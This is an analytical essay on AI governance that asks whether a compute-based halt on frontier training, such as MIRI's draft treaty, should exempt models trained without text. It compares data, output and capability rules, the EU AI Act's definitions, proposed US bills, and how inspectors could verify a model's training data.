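The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that limits training by the amount of computation:

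- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without approval.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer has to report the training run in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal. This is slightly less than the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model.
- Further training of an existing model is illegal above 10²³ FLOP.

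These limits apply regardless of the training data. The definitions, which also appear in *Article II* on the If Anyone Builds It website, cover AI that acts in the physical world and training by reinforcement learning or self-play, so they include robot models and game-playing agents. The draft also assumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A company that secretly trained a very large driving model therefore couldn't defend itself by pointing out that the model only drives.

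But the company could ask for permission. The coalition's technical body may authorize carve-outs, including ones above 10²⁴ FLOP, for self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety evaluations and other activities its director considers safe. The United States and China could each veto a carve-out. *Article IV*, the version on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, instead requires a two-thirds vote of the agreement's Executive Council. MIRI's later *Summary* keeps the same thresholds.

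The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants to stop the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless their developers can guarantee the systems' safety. A system counts as more powerful if it has over 10¹² parameters, used over 10²⁵ FLOP in training or is likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. The proposal excludes narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, but doesn't define "narrow".

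The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. That is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a simpler criterion. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language (including speech and code) or turn text into images or video. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), an earlier draft set the threshold at 10²².

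A model that meets the criterion isn't general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech. An unusually general model is general-purpose even if it doesn't meet the criterion. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the guidelines aren't legally binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The EU amended the AI Act in May 2026. The amendment dealt with problems such as missing technical standards and postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, timeline updated October 2026). The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

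In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Developers would need a permit to work on "advanced" AI. The head of the department would decide what counts as advanced (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three other proposals in Congress. Under all three, a new regulator would evaluate advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones.

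| Text | Status in December 2026 | Models covered | Narrow models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | Models that can do a wide range of tasks | Not general-purpose |
| Commission's guidelines | Non-binding guidance | Over 10²³ FLOP, and generates language, or images or video from text | Excluded case by case |
| MIRI's draft | Proposal | All training above 10²² FLOP, with a ban above 10²⁴ | Carve-outs by application |
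| PauseAI's plan | Proposal | General models more powerful than GPT-4 | Excluded, but not defined |
| Sanders's bill | Proposal | "Advanced" AI | Up to the head of the department |

Unlike a halt, the EU's law allows general-purpose models but requires their providers to document them, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models have further safety duties. If the Commission wrongly leaves out a text-free model, some documents won't be written, but the same mistake under a halt could allow the kind of model the halt was meant to stop.

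### What could developers train without an exemption?

MIRI's draft would leave text-free research a lot of room even with no exemption. Take a video model with 7 billion parameters, about the size of the largest GEN-0 robot models, that learns from one frame per second at 256 codes per frame. At six FLOP per parameter for each code, it could process

10²⁴ / (6 × 7 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.4 × 10¹³ codes

before reaching the ban. That is about 26 million hours of video, or 26 times as much as V-JEPA 2 used. With all 30 frames per second, it would be about 860,000 hours.

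Smaller projects wouldn't have to report their training. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP. The larger BabyZWM took about a day to train on 64 processors. If those were H100s, its training used at most about half that much computation.

An exemption would therefore matter mainly for very large projects. Tests of today's small video-only models provide only limited evidence of what those projects would produce.

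### Three rules and four models

A regulator could define the exemption by a model's training data, output or abilities. A data rule would exempt any model trained without text, including captions and written instructions. An output rule would exempt any model that can't produce language, which is close to the Commission's criterion. A capability rule would exempt any model that fails a broad set of tests.

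The table applies the rules to four hypothetical models, each large enough for a halt to cover. The driving model learns from car cameras and the driver's steering. The world model learns from silent video, as V-JEPA 2 did. The robot model starts from random parameters and learns from recordings of people working, and some of the recordings are labeled with instructions. The game agent practices in generated worlds and receives its goals as formulas, like the agents in XLand.

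| Model | Data rule: no text | Output rule: no language | Capability rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving model | Exempt, if road signs don't count | Exempt | Probably exempt |
| Video-only world model | Exempt, if writing in the video doesn't count | Exempt | Exempt if it is like today's models |
| Robot model trained from scratch | Not exempt | Exempt | Uncertain |
| Game-trained agent | Depends on whether the formulas count | Exempt | Exempt if it is like today's agents |

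The output rule exempts all four, since they produce steering, predictions, movements or button presses. The Commission's own examples of models that don't meet its criterion include one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to play chess or video games and one that models the weather or physical systems. But a world model that builds scenes from written prompts, such as Genie 3, could meet the criterion because it turns text into video.

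The rules differ most in how they treat the robot model. The data rule subjects it to the halt because of a few written labels, which may have contributed very little. The output rule exempts it even if it can learn almost any manual job from one demonstration. The result of a capability test would depend on whether testers count opening jars, folding shirts and repairing engines as many tasks or one family of tasks.

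The data and output rules can also go badly wrong in two other cases. Neither rule exempts a speech-transcription model, because it learns from text and produces text, although it can do only one job. The output rule would exempt a large language model if a developer replaced the part that produces words with a part that moves a robot arm. The modified model would still contain most of what the language model learned, and a little more training could probably restore its ability to write.

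The data rule also has to deal with writing inside recordings. Counting any visible word as text would disqualify every driving model, because of road signs. But if visible words didn't count at all, a developer could train a model on millions of hours of programmers' screens and call it text-free, even though it would see code being written and corrected and would produce keystrokes. A workable rule would have to ban recordings of screens and documents, treat records of typing as text, and limit how much other writing recordings can contain.

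A rule based on capability fits the purpose of a halt best, but nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do. Scher and colleagues would also prefer such a rule, but they limit computation instead because a developer can estimate it in advance.

### The case for an exemption

Many of the dangers that motivate a halt involve code and text. MIRI's draft is meant to stop AI progress before a model can automate AI research, because such a model might help build a much better one within months. AI research requires reading papers and writing programs, which a text-free model can't do, and interpreting results, which no text-free model has shown it can do.

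Cyberattacks also depend on code. Hashim and colleagues report that the US National Security Agency called for immediate upgrades to cryptography standards in December 2026, after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. Finding a weakness in a cipher takes mathematics that no text-free model has come close to doing. Propaganda and fraud mostly need words too. Biological weapons are a mixed case, because designing one draws on written science, but a robot could learn the laboratory skills to make one from recordings.

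The Commission's guidelines give a general version of this argument. Models that generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities." This is true of the models that exist in 2026, but it doesn't show that no other kind of data could ever produce such a range. The guidelines also allow for unusually general models that don't generate language.

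A halt without exemptions could also do real harm. Scher and colleagues think the halt they propose might have to last for decades. If larger driving models caused fewer crashes, or larger robot models could care for people at home, people would go without those benefits for that long. An agreement that banned less would also be easier for governments to sign.

These are good reasons to permit driving models and household robots. They are weaker reasons to exempt every model trained without text, because that exemption would also cover models that developers are trying to make as general as possible.

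### The case against

Physical skills can be dangerous when people misuse them. A drone that could fly through an unfamiliar building and find a particular person would need vision, navigation and fast control, but hardly any language. A robot that can carry boxes across a cluttered warehouse could carry ammunition across rough ground. A text-free model could therefore contribute to two of the risks that Scher and colleagues list: military capabilities that encourage a first strike, and automation fast enough to destabilize economies.

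Whether this counts against an exemption depends on the purpose of the halt. MIRI mainly aims to prevent AI from escaping human control, and it treats protection against other harms as a bonus. Someone who shares only that aim could exempt a capable drone model and leave it to arms control, but someone who wants the halt to prevent dangerous military uses or mass unemployment couldn't.

A more serious objection to both is that a text-free model can later be trained on text. Under MIRI's draft, a developer could train an exempt model on video without limit, then train it further with up to 10²² FLOP without telling anyone. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that is enough for about 240 billion tokens of text, or over a thousand times as many words as a child hears by age 13. With the inspectors' approval, the developer could use ten times as much. If the model had already learned to plan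 and reason from video, this might be plenty for it to learn to read and write code.

Joining the model to an existing language model, as Meta's researchers did with V-JEPA 2, could be cheaper still. Suppose a developer connects a huge exempt video model to a language model with 8 billion parameters, keeps the video model fixed and trains the language model on 100 million examples of 1,000 tokens each. That takes

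6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 10¹¹ ≈ 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP

plus the cost of running the video model, which could be larger but needn't involve any further training of it. The draft lets people go on using language models that already exist, so the missing half of the system would be easy to find. The EU has a similar gap. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation.

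No one has shown that a very large video model would make a language model much better at research or hacking. The improvements shown so far are in understanding video and predicting what happens next. But a halt is a precaution against abilities that nobody has seen yet, so this lack of evidence should not be enough to justify an exemption.

An exemption would also draw money and talent to text-free models. Companies that could no longer train larger language models would still have their chips and engineers, and the obvious use for both would be the largest text-free models they could build. They might well find the training objective that video models still lack. Scher and colleagues raise a similar concern, that an agreement limited to machine learning might push researchers into new kinds of AI outside its definitions.

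A regulator who relied on written tests might not notice if a text-free model became generally capable, because the model couldn't take the tests. The Commission may use benchmarks to identify general-purpose models in the future, and the bills in Congress depend on evaluations. If all the tests are in words, they will exempt text-free models by accident.

### What an inspector could check

MIRI's draft gives inspectors a lot of access. For any training run above 10²² FLOP, the developer has to hand over the training code and an estimate of the computation, and allow supervised access to all the data. Inspectors can also ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. To verify a claim that a model is text-free, they could take the following steps:

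1. Confirm that every part of the model starts from random parameters, or find out how the developer trained the parts that don't. A borrowed image encoder may have learned from captions.
2. Draw clips at random from the declared data, and look and listen for language.
3. Choose a stretch between two checkpoints and rerun the training with the declared code and data. If the result differs by more than rounding errors would explain, the developer probably used something else.

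Random sampling is a good way to find anything common. If screen recordings make up 0.1% of the clips, a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If they make up 2.5%, about 120 clips are enough for the same chance. Web text made a large difference to Manakul and colleagues' speech models at that share.

Deliberately hidden text is harder to detect. A developer could encode a textbook in a video's background as patterns too faint for a viewer to notice. Inspectors might find the hidden text by reading the code that prepares the data, but a network can also learn a simple cipher without being given the key.

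The outside of a data center shows much less. The cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic listed in the draft could help to show that a large training run is under way, but probably not whether the model is learning from films or from books. That distinction would matter only if there were an exemption, because otherwise any run above the limit would be illegal. Inspectors would then have to examine the data, which a carmaker may consider a trade secret and an army would certainly want to keep secret. In its draft, MIRI already expects intelligence agencies and armies to resist monitoring of their data centers, and the exemption would give them a harmless explanation for a very large run.

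The EU requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. A text-free model will usually fall outside the EU's criterion for general-purpose models, so its developer won't have to publish anything that would let outsiders check whether it really is text-free.

### Options between a ban and an exemption

The mildest change to MIRI's draft would keep the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP for everyone but make approval easier for text-free models below it. The draft already allows a presumption of approval between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP for activities that the technical body considers safe, and the body could add text-free training to these. Developers could then train models well beyond BabyZWM with little delay, while inspectors would still see the code and data.

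A developer who needed more training compute than the halt allows could apply for an exemption for a particular use. The intended use is a better basis for an exemption than the absence of text, because a carmaker can explain why it needs a larger model and an inspector can check whether the data are about driving. The approval should still cap training compute, because a driving model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP on every road video in existence might learn a good deal about people as well as traffic, and nobody could guarantee in advance that it would remain narrow.

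Tests without words, such as unfamiliar games or puzzles explained by example, would make such a ceiling more flexible. Inspectors could test a checkpoint each time the training computation doubled, which would mean three or four tests between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. They could compare the model's scores on tasks related to its purpose with its scores on unrelated tasks. If the driving model got better only at driving, training would continue. If it also began to solve number puzzles, the technical body could pause the run.

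The testers would have to try hard to bring out what the model can do. BabyZWM can outline objects only because its designers found a way to prompt it to, and a careless tester would have concluded that it couldn't. A fair test would therefore allow some training on each new task. It should also include a version of the model connected to the best available language model, since a user might build one.

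The agreement would also have to limit what happens to a model after approval. The simplest way is to count all the computation together. If a developer trains a text-free model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP under an exemption and then adds text, or connects the model to a language model, the total should count as a new training run above the ban's threshold and need new permission. This rule is hard to enforce once the parameters are public, because someone can do the extra training on a few unmonitored chips. Developers of models above the threshold would therefore have to keep the parameters secure and could not release them openly.

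Regulators could tighten these rules if a text-free model did unexpectedly well. MIRI's draft lets the technical body's director change the computation thresholds immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China agree to keep it. A lower threshold also only affects future training. A model that already exists can be copied, so it is much safer to start with a low ceiling and raise it as test results come in than to start with an exemption and try to withdraw it.
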